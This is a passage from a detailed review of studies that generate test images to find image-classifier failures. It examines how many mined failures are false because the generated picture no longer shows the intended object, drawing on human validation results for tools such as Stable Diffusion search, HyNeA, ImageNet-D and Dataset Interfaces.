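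With plain sampling from a prompt, the generator makes errors at a fixed rate g. A search selects for those errors. It can draw 6,250 pictures from one seed (25 in each of 250 rounds), mostly from vectors that have already lowered the classifier's confidence, and only one picture has to get a negative score.

The adaptive step adds to the problem because δ doubles after each round without improvement, so ten such rounds in a row multiply it by 1,024. If a classifier withstands small changes, the search therefore tends to move further from its seed, which gives the object more chances to change before the classifier makes a mistake. Restricting the range of each entry limits how far the vector can go, but the procedure doesn't check that the picture still shows a teddy bear.

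A high success rate for the search is therefore weak evidence against a classifier. One classifier that Maryam and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 99.46% on handwritten digits. With the larger of two initial step sizes, the search with Stable Diffusion found apparent failures from all 87 usable seeds, after 27 rounds on average, but people confirmed only 12 of them.

### Five test generators, checked by 220 people

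Riccio and Tonella had already compared five older tools on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the photographed house numbers of SVHN, and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of an existing image, for example by changing the brightness or adding noise. Sinvad changes one entry of a latent vector at a time, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generator's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit to a line drawing and moves the control points of its curves.

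None of the five uses a text-to-image model. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations rely on two earlier kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses images into short vectors and learns to rebuild them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

Each tool supplied 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. The intended label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two assessors from a crowdsourcing site labelled each image or marked it as outside the task's domain, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. The last column below is the number of valid images multiplied by the share that kept their label. It is an upper limit, because the published shares may also leave out images that the two assessors labelled differently.

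| Task and tool | Images with agreement | Valid, of those | Label kept, of valid | True failures, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 93 of 100 | 81% | 92% | 69 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 100% | 99% | 98 |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 96 of 100 | 100% | 58% | 56 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 99% | 54% | 50 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 96 of 100 | 100% | 93% | 89 |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 68 of 100 | 77% | 79% | 41 |
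| SVHN, DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 74 of 100 | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 76 of 100 | 61% | 9% | 4 |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 20 of 20 | 90% | 94% | 17 |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100% | 95% | 19 |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 10 of 20 | 60% | 83% | 5 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

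People confirmed at most about 72% of the mined failures on MNIST, 23% on SVHN and 76% on ImageNet. On MNIST, the two tools that use a generative model did worst. Nearly all of their images were legible digits, but over 40% no longer showed the original 5. The problem was more extreme in Sinvad's house numbers, where one image that began as a 5 looks like a 1 to people.

DLFuzz has the best record on MNIST, but the failures it finds may be the least useful, because it adds noise meant to be nearly invisible. Riccio and Tonella consider such pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, since this corruption rarely occurs without a deliberate attack or a faulty camera.

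The SVHN results probably understate how often the tools preserve an image's label. DLFuzz's noise should seldom turn one digit into another, yet people judged that only half of its valid house-number images kept their label. They may have misread some of the digits, because the images are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit. A control set of unaltered house numbers would have shown how often people misread them.

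The ImageNet results come from only one class, with 20 images per tool. Feature Perturbations had a perfect score, but a sample this small is still compatible with up to about 14% of its reported failures being false.

### Automated validators based on reconstruction error

Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, designed to automate this work. Each uses a VAE trained to reconstruct the classifier's training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image lies outside the task's domain.

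SelfOracle and DAIV set their thresholds for rejecting images differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images and picks a threshold that would reject a chosen share of those images, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01%. DAIV also needs a set of images that are clearly outside the domain, such as pictures of clothing for the digit task, and chooses the threshold that best separates these from the training images.

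On average, the two validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted 88% of the images, averaged the same way, so a rule that accepts every image would have agreed with them more often than the validators did.

The validators were also poor at finding invalid images. People judged 95 of the images invalid, of which DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of these were DeepJanus's house numbers, which are black and white and so look unlike anything in SVHN. The validators rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including 46 that people could read. Among the 65 invalid images from other tools and tasks, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none. A stricter threshold for SelfOracle would catch more invalid images but also reject more valid ones.

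On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 80 images. Four of these came from Sinvad and did not look like any real object to people. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such a varied dataset learns enough low-level features to reconstruct almost anything.

Even a better threshold would not catch a 5 that has turned into a clean 1, because the VAE can reconstruct the 1 easily and isn't given the intended label to compare it with.

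### Stable Diffusion and two older kinds of generator

Maryam and colleagues ran their search with VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They say that no earlier tool for testing image classifiers manipulated Stable Diffusion's latent vector. They used MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and each of the two ImageNet classes, and generated 100 starting images per generator and task.

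The 364 assessors worked in pairs, as in the earlier study. The published counts give the share of all mined failures that people confirmed. For the larger initial step size, these are the results:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
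| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |
| All tasks | 72 of 243 (30%) | 129 of 432 (30%) | 162 of 429 (38%) |

With the smaller step size, people confirmed 271 of 715 mined failures, or 38%. Across both step sizes, they confirmed 634 of 1,819, or 35%. Counting every changed prediction as a classifier error would have overstated the number of true failures almost threefold.

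This 35% is a low estimate, because an image counts as valid only if both assessors placed it in the domain. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded disagreements, but they report percentages of all the misclassified images, so a disputed image lowers the percentage that is valid. Riccio and Tonella removed disputed images from the total, which can change the result a great deal. By their method, 60% of Sinvad's ImageNet images were valid, but both assessors called only six of the 20 images valid, which is 30%.

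Disagreement about validity explains few of the unconfirmed teddy bear images from Stable Diffusion. Both assessors called 82 of the 87 images valid, so they disagreed about validity on at most five. The other 36 unconfirmed images show something recognisable, but the assessors did not agree that it was a teddy bear. For MNIST, by contrast, only 35 of the 87 images passed as digits.

The classifier may still be wrong on some unconfirmed images. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the classifier labels it "7", both the generator and the classifier are wrong. The counts do not separate these cases from those where the classifier was right.

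The results for the two ImageNet classes were 53% and 86%, and the results for the other 998 are unknown. Pizza may be easier to distort without making it unrecognizable, because a flat disc with rearranged toppings is still a pizza, while a teddy bear needs a face. Of the two classes, Riccio and Tonella used only pizza.

Stable Diffusion's results broadly fit the expectation that false failures dominate when the classifier is strong. People confirmed only 14% and 4% of its failures on the two digit tasks, where the classifiers' accuracy is 99% and 95%. The confirmed share rises to 43% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 86%, and is higher still on ImageNet, where accuracy is 75%. The GAN's results don't fit this pattern, with 44% confirmed on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10, so the quality of the generator must also matter. On MNIST, Stable Diffusion's seeds were classified correctly less often than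 those of the VAE and the GAN, perhaps because, as Maryam and colleagues suggest, it had learned from colour pictures and had to adapt to grey ones.

A low guidance scale may have made some of Stable Diffusion's mutants lose their intended labels. Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 for the mutants. They say that this promotes label adherence during mutation, but a lower value weakens the prompt's influence on the image while the search is pushing it away from the intended label. Lowering the guidance scale also changes the image even if the noise stays the same, so a mutant can differ from its seed by more than its mutation. Rerunning the search at 3.5 would show how many mutants lost their labels because of the lower value.

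Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger step harms validity or label preservation. This holds for most combinations of generator and task, where the share of failures that people confirmed rises or falls slightly with the larger step. The exception is Stable Diffusion on SVHN, where people confirmed 15 of 66 mined failures with the smaller step and 4 of 95 with the larger one (p ≈ 0.001). Maryam and colleagues also state in the text that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven.

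### Keeping the picture close to where it started

One response is to confine the search to typical images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) does this with truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards the centre of the latent space. Two assessors saw only a mined image and its source class, and said whether the image was a valid example of that class, so one question covered both validity and the label. Without truncation they approved 11 of 25 MNIST images (44%), the same rate as for the GAN in the earlier study. At a truncation level of 0.6 they approved 80%, and each approved failure took fewer seeds than the 42 needed without truncation. The samples are small, and a search confined to typical images may miss the unusual scenes that make it worthwhile, but on this evidence truncation removes many more false failures than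 true ones.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes a riskier approach. It pairs each seed image with anchors from other classes and uses each anchor to direct a mutation, which seems like it could easily change the object. The paper treats a changed prediction as a signal for testers, not as a definite error. It uses distances between image representations to judge whether the mutated image has stayed close in meaning to its seed.

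Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, replace random mutation with HyNeA, which attaches a small trainable network to a frozen diffusion model and adjusts that network separately for each test image. The adjustment minimises the pixel distance between the current picture and the original plus the classifier's loss on a chosen wrong label. The pixel term penalises large changes, which the fitness function of Maryam and colleagues does not. But it does not measure whether the object itself has changed, so a small change in the right place could turn a hen into a cock, both of which are among the study's ten ImageNet classes.

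Every HyNeA search on ImageNet got the classifier to give the chosen wrong answer, after about 16 to 25 queries on average. The search of Maryam and colleagues needed about 280 to 700 queries. Mimicry, a third method that blends the latent vectors of two classes, needed about 2,500.

Twenty people gave usable answers in the human check. For each class and method, they each rated the realism of one picture and said whether it contained an instance of the intended class.

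| Method | Label preserved | Realism, from 0 to 1 | "Unsure" answers | Different images rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.75 | 2.5% | 20 |
| Search by Maryam and colleagues | 46.3% | 0.44 | 7.5% | 4 |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.39 | 7.5% | 20 |

These are shares of ratings, and the published averages and spreads match a scoring in which "unsure" counts as half a yes. If only a clear yes counts, the rates are 77.5%, 42.5% and 25%. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to hold up despite the small sample. HyNeA's own rate is much less certain, because with only 20 images the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%.

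The comparison with Maryam and colleagues is weaker. Their search supports only teddy bears and pizzas, so its score comes from four images, and one image can change it by 25 percentage points. In the original study, people confirmed 68% (109 of 160) of the teddy bears and pizzas made with Stable Diffusion and the larger step. The newer study used stronger classifiers, which may have forced larger changes to the pictures, but four images are too few to show that. Riccio and Stocco worked on both studies, so it seems unlikely that they reran their earlier method carelessly.

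Agreement among the raters was only fair (Fleiss' κ = 0.336, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). This may be partly because five of the ten classes are sharks or rays, and few people can tell an electric ray from a stingray.

Weissl and colleagues had people check only the ImageNet images. HyNeA also changed every targeted prediction on a set of generated faces, where the classifier predicts attributes such as eyeglasses or a smile. But Weissl and colleagues describe the method as making an attribute appear or disappear, and if the glasses really vanish from the face, a classifier that stops predicting them is correct. The 100% success rate on faces therefore can't be treated as the classifier's failure rate. The same problem applies to a third test, in which the method stopped a detector from detecting objects in road scenes, because the objects may also have vanished from the images.

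### Adding the intended category to the goal of the search

The diffusion method of Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, makes the category an explicit part of the search. At each denoising step it nudges the picture x towards a higher value of

S = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·h(x)·t

The first term is the classifier's loss on the intended label y, which grows as the classifier gets the picture more wrong. In the second term, h(x) is CLIP's numerical summary of the picture and t is its summary of the category's name. Their product is large when the picture resembles the category by CLIP's measure. The weight λ sets how much this resemblance counts.

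Yu and colleagues measure success mainly by the share of generated images that the classifier gets wrong. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that share is 71.5%, compared with 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff, two earlier diffusion methods. They also use FID to compare the generated images with photographs that the classifier had misclassified, and score better than both earlier methods. Neither measure shows whether the generated images match their labels.

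On that question, they looked at pictures themselves and published examples, but did not publish a human validation rate. They object that one of AdvDiffuser's cats looks more like a tiger. Their own examples include cats that the classifier labelled "tiger", a mistake they suggest is due to the animals' tiger-like colour and stripes. Without labels from people who don't know which method made each picture, it is hard to tell which pictures show striped cats and which show tigers.

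In a more informative experiment in the appendix, Yu and colleagues varied λ on NICO++, a collection of photographs in 60 categories, and recorded the ResNet-50's error rate on the generated images. The error rate was 41.3% with no conformity term and 15.9% with λ = 0.1. The term may have removed false failures, or it may have made the pictures more typical and so easier to classify. Labelling a hundred mined failures at each setting would distinguish the two. The value they chose, λ = 0.0001, lowers the error rate by only 1.1 points. They report that the term helps pictures stay in their category, but at this weight it cannot have removed many false failures unless new failures replaced them.

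How strongly the generator is pushed toward images the classifier gets wrong matters more. Raising this strength from 10, the setting used on NICO++, to 50 increased the error rate from 40.2% to 73.8%. Above 20, however, many more pictures no longer matched their category, so a tester who ranked settings by error rate alone would favor those that produce more mismatched pictures.

Results from another classifier limit how many of these failures can be false, as they did for the Imagen failures. Yu and colleagues ran a Vision Transformer on the NICO++ images made to fool the ResNet-50, and it got only 6.4% of them wrong. If the Vision Transformer would miss the label on 90% of the images that don't show the labeled object, at most 18% of the ResNet-50's mined failures are false. Most of the NICO++ failures are therefore probably true, though they may depend on patterns that affect only the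 ResNet-50, since the method used that network's gradients. On ImageNet, the Vision Transformer got 39% of the images wrong, so up to 61% of the mined failures could be false.

None of these studies looked for the individual failures on photographs. This would be hard to do because a latent vector, unlike a description such as "crayfish in net", can't be typed into an image search. The closest substitute is a retraining experiment in which Yu and colleagues added their generated images to the NICO++ training data. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.1% on held-out photographs and from 69.6% to 71.5% on photographs from settings absent from its training. Adding images from the same generator without any search gave 83.3% and 70.0%, while adding AdvDiffuser's images lowered accuracy to 81.5% and 69.4%.

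Yu and colleagues infer that their labels are mostly right and that AdvDiffuser's are more often wrong. The gain does suggest that many of their labels are right, because wrong labels would be expected to hurt. But it is indirect evidence about the mined failures, since the classifier had already labelled about 60% of the added images correctly. Their explanation for AdvDiffuser is less certain. The Vision Transformer failed on only 7.8% of AdvDiffuser's NICO++ images, which limits false failures to about 22% of those mined, so artifacts may have caused some of the harm that Yu and colleagues attribute to wrong labels.

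## ImageNet-D: generated images that several models get wrong

A search aimed at one classifier may find only errors that other classifiers don't make. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *ImageNet-D* by keeping only generated images that four models all get wrong. Their public test set contains 4,835 pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings, textures and materials.

### From object names to a test set

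Zhang and colleagues used 113 object categories that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, a dataset of object photographs. They paired every category with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from an existing dataset called Broden. Each pair became a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather". The category in the prompt is the image's intended label.

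Most of the generated images were easy for the CLIP model ViT-L/14, which gave the intended label for 95.8% of the background images, 94.0% of the texture images and 93.8% of the material images. Its accuracy was lower on photographs, at 74.6% for ImageNet and 66.9% for ObjectNet. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept an image only if four "surrogate" models all missed the intended label. The surrogates were CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of it with a higher input resolution, a smaller CLIP model built on a ResNet-50, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. After a human check, 3,764 background images, 498 texture images and 573 material images remained.

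The paper doesn't give the size of the original pool of Stable Diffusion images, but it must have had at least about 107,000, because CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified every image in the final set and only 4% to 6% of the pool. The final set is therefore at most 4.5% of the pool, so even a low generator error rate could account for much of the final set.

### Why agreement among models doesn't show who is wrong

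One prompt was for a plunger on a badminton court, and CLIP labeled the image "tennis racket". Models that have learned to associate rackets with courts could all make this mistake, and that shared weakness would be worth finding. But if Stable Diffusion had drawn a racket, all four models would also miss the intended label, even though "racket" would be correct. The generator could have learned the same association as the models, as with the bees on flowers.

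Let H₄ be the chance that all four models reject a misdrawn image, and E₄ the chance that they all miss a correctly drawn one. With g again the share of misdrawn images, the false share of the mined failures is

g·H₄ / (g·H₄ + (1 − g)·E₄).

Keeping only images that four models get wrong raises the share of false failures if it removes a larger proportion of the true failures than of the false ones. This usually happens, because an object missing from the image tends to make every competent model fail, whereas models often differ in which correctly drawn images they get wrong.

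In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 images, 2,000 are misdrawn, 4,900 are correctly drawn but hard, and the remaining 93,100 are easy. Each model rejects 90% of the misdrawn images, misses 60% of the hard ones, and misses 2% of the easy ones. Within each group, the models fail independently of one another, so their true errors are correlated only because every model misses hard images more often than easy ones.

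| Kind of image | In the pool | Missed by one given model | Missed by all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdrawn | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,312 |
| Correctly drawn, hard | 4,900 | 2,940 | 635 |
| Correctly drawn, easy | 93,100 | 1,862 | 0 |
| False share of failures | | 27% | 67% |

The four-model rule keeps 73% of the false failures but only 13% of the true ones. If the models had all missed the same correctly drawn images, the rule would have kept all 4,802 true failures, and 21% of the failures it kept would have been false. If their true errors had been independent, it would have kept fewer than one true failure.

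The actual surrogates probably share more errors than the models in this example, since three of them are CLIP models and two of those are nearly the same network. This overlap makes the rule less strict, so it discards fewer true failures. But passing the rule is also weaker evidence of a weakness common to different kinds of model than it would be with four less similar surrogates.

The pool's accuracy gives a rough idea of how serious the problem could be. CLIP ViT-L/14 missed 4.2% of the background images, so the share that all four models missed is at most 4.2%. Suppose Stable Diffusion drew 2% of these images incorrectly and all four models missed 66% of those, as in the example. False failures would then be 1.3% of the pool and at least 31% of the mined failures. The 2% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Wiles and colleagues found that 3.95% of Imagen's pictures did not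 show the intended class, even though its prompts were simpler.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates from one to eight. As the number rose, three models that weren't used to select the images did worse on them, though the decline slowed after four surrogates. Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the images got harder. A growing share of false failures would produce the same decline, since false failures also transfer to new models.

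### The same rule on photographs with corrected labels

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect of this selection rule on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Guo took the correct answers from ReImageNet, the relabelling presented in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). ReImageNet's annotators started from scratch and drew a box around each noticeable object. Judged against ReImageNet, 11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong.

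When a ResNet-50 alone had to fail, 23.5% of the photographs survived the selection, and 27.6% of the survivors had a wrong label. With the four ImageNet-D surrogates, 10.8% survived, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label. Guo relates these quantities by

θ = π·c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, f the share of all images that survive, and θ the share of survivors with a wrong label. Solving for c shows that about 58% of the mislabelled photographs survived the single model and 40% survived all four. For correctly labelled photographs, the corresponding shares are about 19% and 7%. So the stricter rule removed nearly two thirds of the true failures but less than a third of the false ones, as one would expect if true errors are only partly correlated.

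The trend continues with more models. When Guo kept only the photographs that all 66 classifiers failed on, 61% were mislabelled. The results also support the earlier calculation that false failures make up a larger share of a better model's apparent mistakes. Wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, an early neural network, and 42% of those of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

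The 41.4% figure can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet-D. ImageNet's wrong labels are annotators' mistakes, and nobody knows whether Stable Diffusion misdraws more or less than 11% of its pictures. CLIP also classifies the generated pictures much more accurately than ImageNet's photographs, so there are fewer true failures, and a given number of false ones makes up a larger share of the total.

Guo's test also leaves out the human check that followed the selection. The quality of ImageNet-D's labels therefore depends on how well that check worked, and such checks have had mixed results in other test sets built from model failures. In ImageNet-A, for which people selected clear images of a single object, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet. After 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed from ImageNet-Hard, 32% of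 the images it took from ImageNet still had no correct answer among those the test accepts, according to ReImageNet.

### A human check that named the expected answer

Graduate students first annotated the images to keep only valid, high-quality ones with a single object class. Zhang and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to assess the quality of the labels. They do not report how many of the four-model failures were discarded. This is the most important omission, because the number would have shown what share of those failures people judged valid.

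Each worker saw an image with the name of the intended category, its definition and a link to its Wikipedia page. For a chair, workers were asked whether they could recognise a chair in the image and whether the object could be used as one. Under the instructions, an image was acceptable if either answer was yes.

Workers practised on two images with known answers, then labelled up to 20 images per task. Each task included one obvious match, one obvious mismatch (such as a ladle presented as a chair), and two images that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed one of these tests. They collected answers from ten workers per image, and 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks. Agreement was 91.09% on a sample of ImageNet-D images.

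The paper doesn't define this agreement, which could be the share of answers that accepted the intended label or the share on which workers agreed with each other. Either way, the sample came from ImageNet-D, which the students had already reviewed, so even a perfect score would not show that 91% of the original mined failures were true failures.

Showing people the intended label makes them more likely to accept it. Someone shown a flat metal utensil with the label "spatula" might accept that label, but might have called the object a spoon without it. The wording of the question also allows for "rare backgrounds, textures, materials, or styles". The question about use is even more lenient. A sturdy crate could pass as a chair because people can sit on it, and a classifier that correctly answers "crate" would then be marked wrong.

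The attention tests do little about this. A worker who knows that a ladle is not a chair may still accept a ladle as a spatula, and confusions between similar objects are the most likely to matter here.

Guo's study measured this bias on a small scale. An annotator saw each photograph with its benchmark label and could answer "correct", "wrong" or "unclear". Among control images with known answers, the annotator accepted four of 14 wrong labels (29%) and rejected none of the correct ones. With only 14 images, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. At the 29% rate, a check like this applied to the invented selection above would have kept 375 of the 1,312 false failures along with the 635 true ones, reducing the false share from 67% to 37%.

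Having ten workers check each image would remove nearly all of these mistakes if the workers erred independently. At an acceptance rate of 29%, a majority of ten would accept a wrong label only about 4% of the time. But all ten see the same suggestion next to the same picture, so if one worker accepts a wrong label for an ambiguous utensil, others probably will too.

People could instead have named the object without seeing a label, or chosen between two categories without being told which was intended. Zhang and colleagues gave vision-language models this two-category choice, but asked people only about the intended category.

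### Accuracy on the selected images

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models, and the table gives percentage accuracy for some of them. The fourth column covers ImageNet photographs that the researchers chose by the same kind of rule, keeping only those that every surrogate got wrong.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet photographs missed by surrogates | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | – | 12.6 |
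| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | – | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 76.0 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 78.7 | – | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion parameters | 86.8 | 80.0 | – | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion parameters | 85.8 | 77.5 | – | 64.8 |

The classifiers were about 40 to 60 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. The researchers chose images that models got wrong, so these drops don't measure how much an unusual background or material harms recognition. CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified about 95% of the pool correctly, but it scores zero on the selected images by construction.

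The last five models in the table are vision-language models. To make their free-text answers easy to score, Zhang and colleagues had them choose between the intended label and the wrong category to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest confidence. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance. On the material images it scored 36.3%, so it usually chose CLIP's wrong answer. LLaVA gets its image features from CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates, so it isn't an independent test of whether the failures transfer. MiniGPT-4 chose the intended label for 72.5% of the same material images.

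The error rates of the better vision-language models also limit how many false failures could remain. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT chose the wrong category for 27.1% of the images. If it would get 90% of misdrawn images wrong, at most 30% of ImageNet-D is misdrawn. The 90% figure is reasonable for images that clearly show the object CLIP named. If the misdrawn images show neither object and the model guesses between the two labels, it would be wrong half the time, and the limit rises to 54%.

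Zhang and colleagues conclude from the comparison with photographs that generated images are about as good as natural ones at exposing failures in new models. All three models in that comparison did worse on the photographs. Some of the difference is probably due to ImageNet's labels, since Guo found that about 41% of the photographs selected by this rule are mislabelled. If CLIP ViT-B/16's answers never matched the wrong labels, its accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs would be about 19%, close to its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. The two sets may therefore be similarly hard, but the comparison doesn't show that the same failures occur in both, because nobody tested CLIP on photographs of the same scenes, such as plungers on badminton courts.

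A training experiment gives more direct evidence about photographs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with 111,098 additional generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet. Fine-tuning with the same number of additional ImageNet photographs raised it to 10.4% and 24.8%, respectively. The generated images helped slightly more than photographs did on ObjectNet, but most of the gain on ImageNet-D did not carry over to ObjectNet's photographs. The ResNet-18 probably did badly on ImageNet-D partly because it had never seen Stable Diffusion's images, which matters little to someone who will use it on photographs.

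The newest models with published ImageNet-D scores appear to be LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, both far behind the vision-language models of 2026. Guo audited the images in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard but not ImageNet-D, and no one else seems to have published new labels for its 4,835 images. If a current model scored much higher, the limit on false failures would fall. If current models stayed near 73%, the images they still missed would be the best ones to show to people without telling them the intended label.

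## Generated images that drift from the original dataset

Even if people confirmed every label in ImageNet-D, the reason for the models' failures could still be unclear. A picture of a plunger on a badminton court may also show an unusual plunger or a camera angle that is rare in ImageNet, and either could confuse the classifier. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried to generate images without such side effects, matching a classifier's training data in everything except one change chosen by the tester.

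### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Vendrow and colleagues use the term "dataset interface" for any method that takes a dataset and a requested change, such as "in the grass", and returns images of a class with that change. The images should show the change and keep the object as it appears in the dataset, and the method should be fast enough to cover many classes.

Taking new photographs gives the most control, but it is slow and, for polar bears, hardly feasible. Searching Bing or the large web collection LAION-5B is faster, but for unusual requests it often finds no image with both the object and the change. Prompting Stable Diffusion with the class name can produce rarer scenes, but the images then show the generator's own typical version of the class.

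These faster methods introduced confounding shifts, changes that nobody requested. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, but both Bing and Stable Diffusion returned almost only empty plates for "a photo of a plate with utensils". If a classifier does worse on these images, the cause could be the utensils or the missing food. Stable Diffusion also produced a different kind of wolf from ImageNet's and arch bridges with different columns. None of these are depiction errors, because the images still show the requested objects.

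### A learned word for each class

To bring the generator closer to the dataset, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion, an existing method that teaches a generator a new word from example pictures. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a vector. Textual Inversion adds a new word S to the vocabulary, leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and looks for the vector v that best fits the examples:

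v* = argmin_v E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, "a photo of a S")‖²

Here z_t is an example picture with noise ε added at level t, and ε_θ is the generator's prediction of that noise when S has the vector v. If most of the plates in the examples hold food, the prediction improves when the word makes the generator more likely to produce images of food.

Vendrow and colleagues learned a new word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by running 3,000 optimisation steps per class on its training photographs. They call the result ImageNet\*. A tester can use these words in an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a S in the grass", where S is the new word.

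Because the method represents all the variety in a class with a single vector, it may capture mainly the most typical examples. Mislabeled photographs can also distort the vector. Since the words come from the same photographs that trained the classifier, the generated images may be easier for it to classify than new photographs of the same objects.

### Plates in the grass

The plates show how large a confounding shift can be. These are a ResNet-50's accuracies on generated plates:

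| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned word, no change | 90% |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75% |
| Learned word, empty plate | 6% |
| Class name, in the grass | 2% |

With the learned word, the classifier loses 15 points when the plate is on grass and 84 when the food is removed. A tester who used only the class name would instead conclude that grass is disastrous for the classifier. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and present the classifier's answers as further evidence that the missing food causes the errors. A few photographs can't give a failure rate, but they show that the problem isn't limited to generated plates.

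If Stable Diffusion did draw plates, the failures behind the 2% are real but wrongly explained, and they reveal a serious weakness. Images that drift from ImageNet can be closer to the ones a model will be given in use. Someone building a machine to sort clean crockery, for example, should care much more about the 6% than about the grass.

### Filtering the images and asking people

Stable Diffusion still makes mistakes with a learned word, so Vendrow and colleagues filtered its images with CLIP. To pass, a generated image of a plate must resemble the caption "a photo of a plate" more closely than the lowest 20% of ImageNet's validation photographs of plates do. It must also resemble a caption describing the change, with a threshold that the researchers set by inspecting a few images at several levels of similarity.

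With no requested change, 92.6% of the images passed. With a change, the pass rate ranged from 89.9% for bright sunlight to 29.9% for an added person. The 92.6% is also a sign of drift, because only about 80% of ImageNet's photographs would pass the same test. By CLIP's measure, the generated images were more typical of their classes than the real photographs.

The filter doesn't catch confounding shifts. For example, an image of an empty plate still fits "a photo of a plate". The filter may also discard correctly drawn images in which the object is small or half hidden, including some that reveal true failures.

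For the human check, five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each grid of 48 images and selected every image that matched a named class or change. They selected images from ImageNet\* more often than images from Bing, both for the object and for the change. LAION's images showed the change about as often as ImageNet\*'s, but more of them lacked the object. Filtering raised the selection rates for ImageNet\*.

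These rates cover samples of all the images, not the mined failures. The comparison also left out Stable Diffusion with class-name prompts, so it doesn't show how much the learned words helped. Workers asked whether a picture contains a plate have no reason to mention that the food is missing.

### Subtracting the generated baseline

A classifier's accuracy may differ between real and generated images even when the generated images have no requested change. To cancel this effect, Vendrow and colleagues compared average accuracy on generated images with and without each change. They made 50,000 images for each of 23 changes, and for each change compared only classes with at least five images left after filtering.

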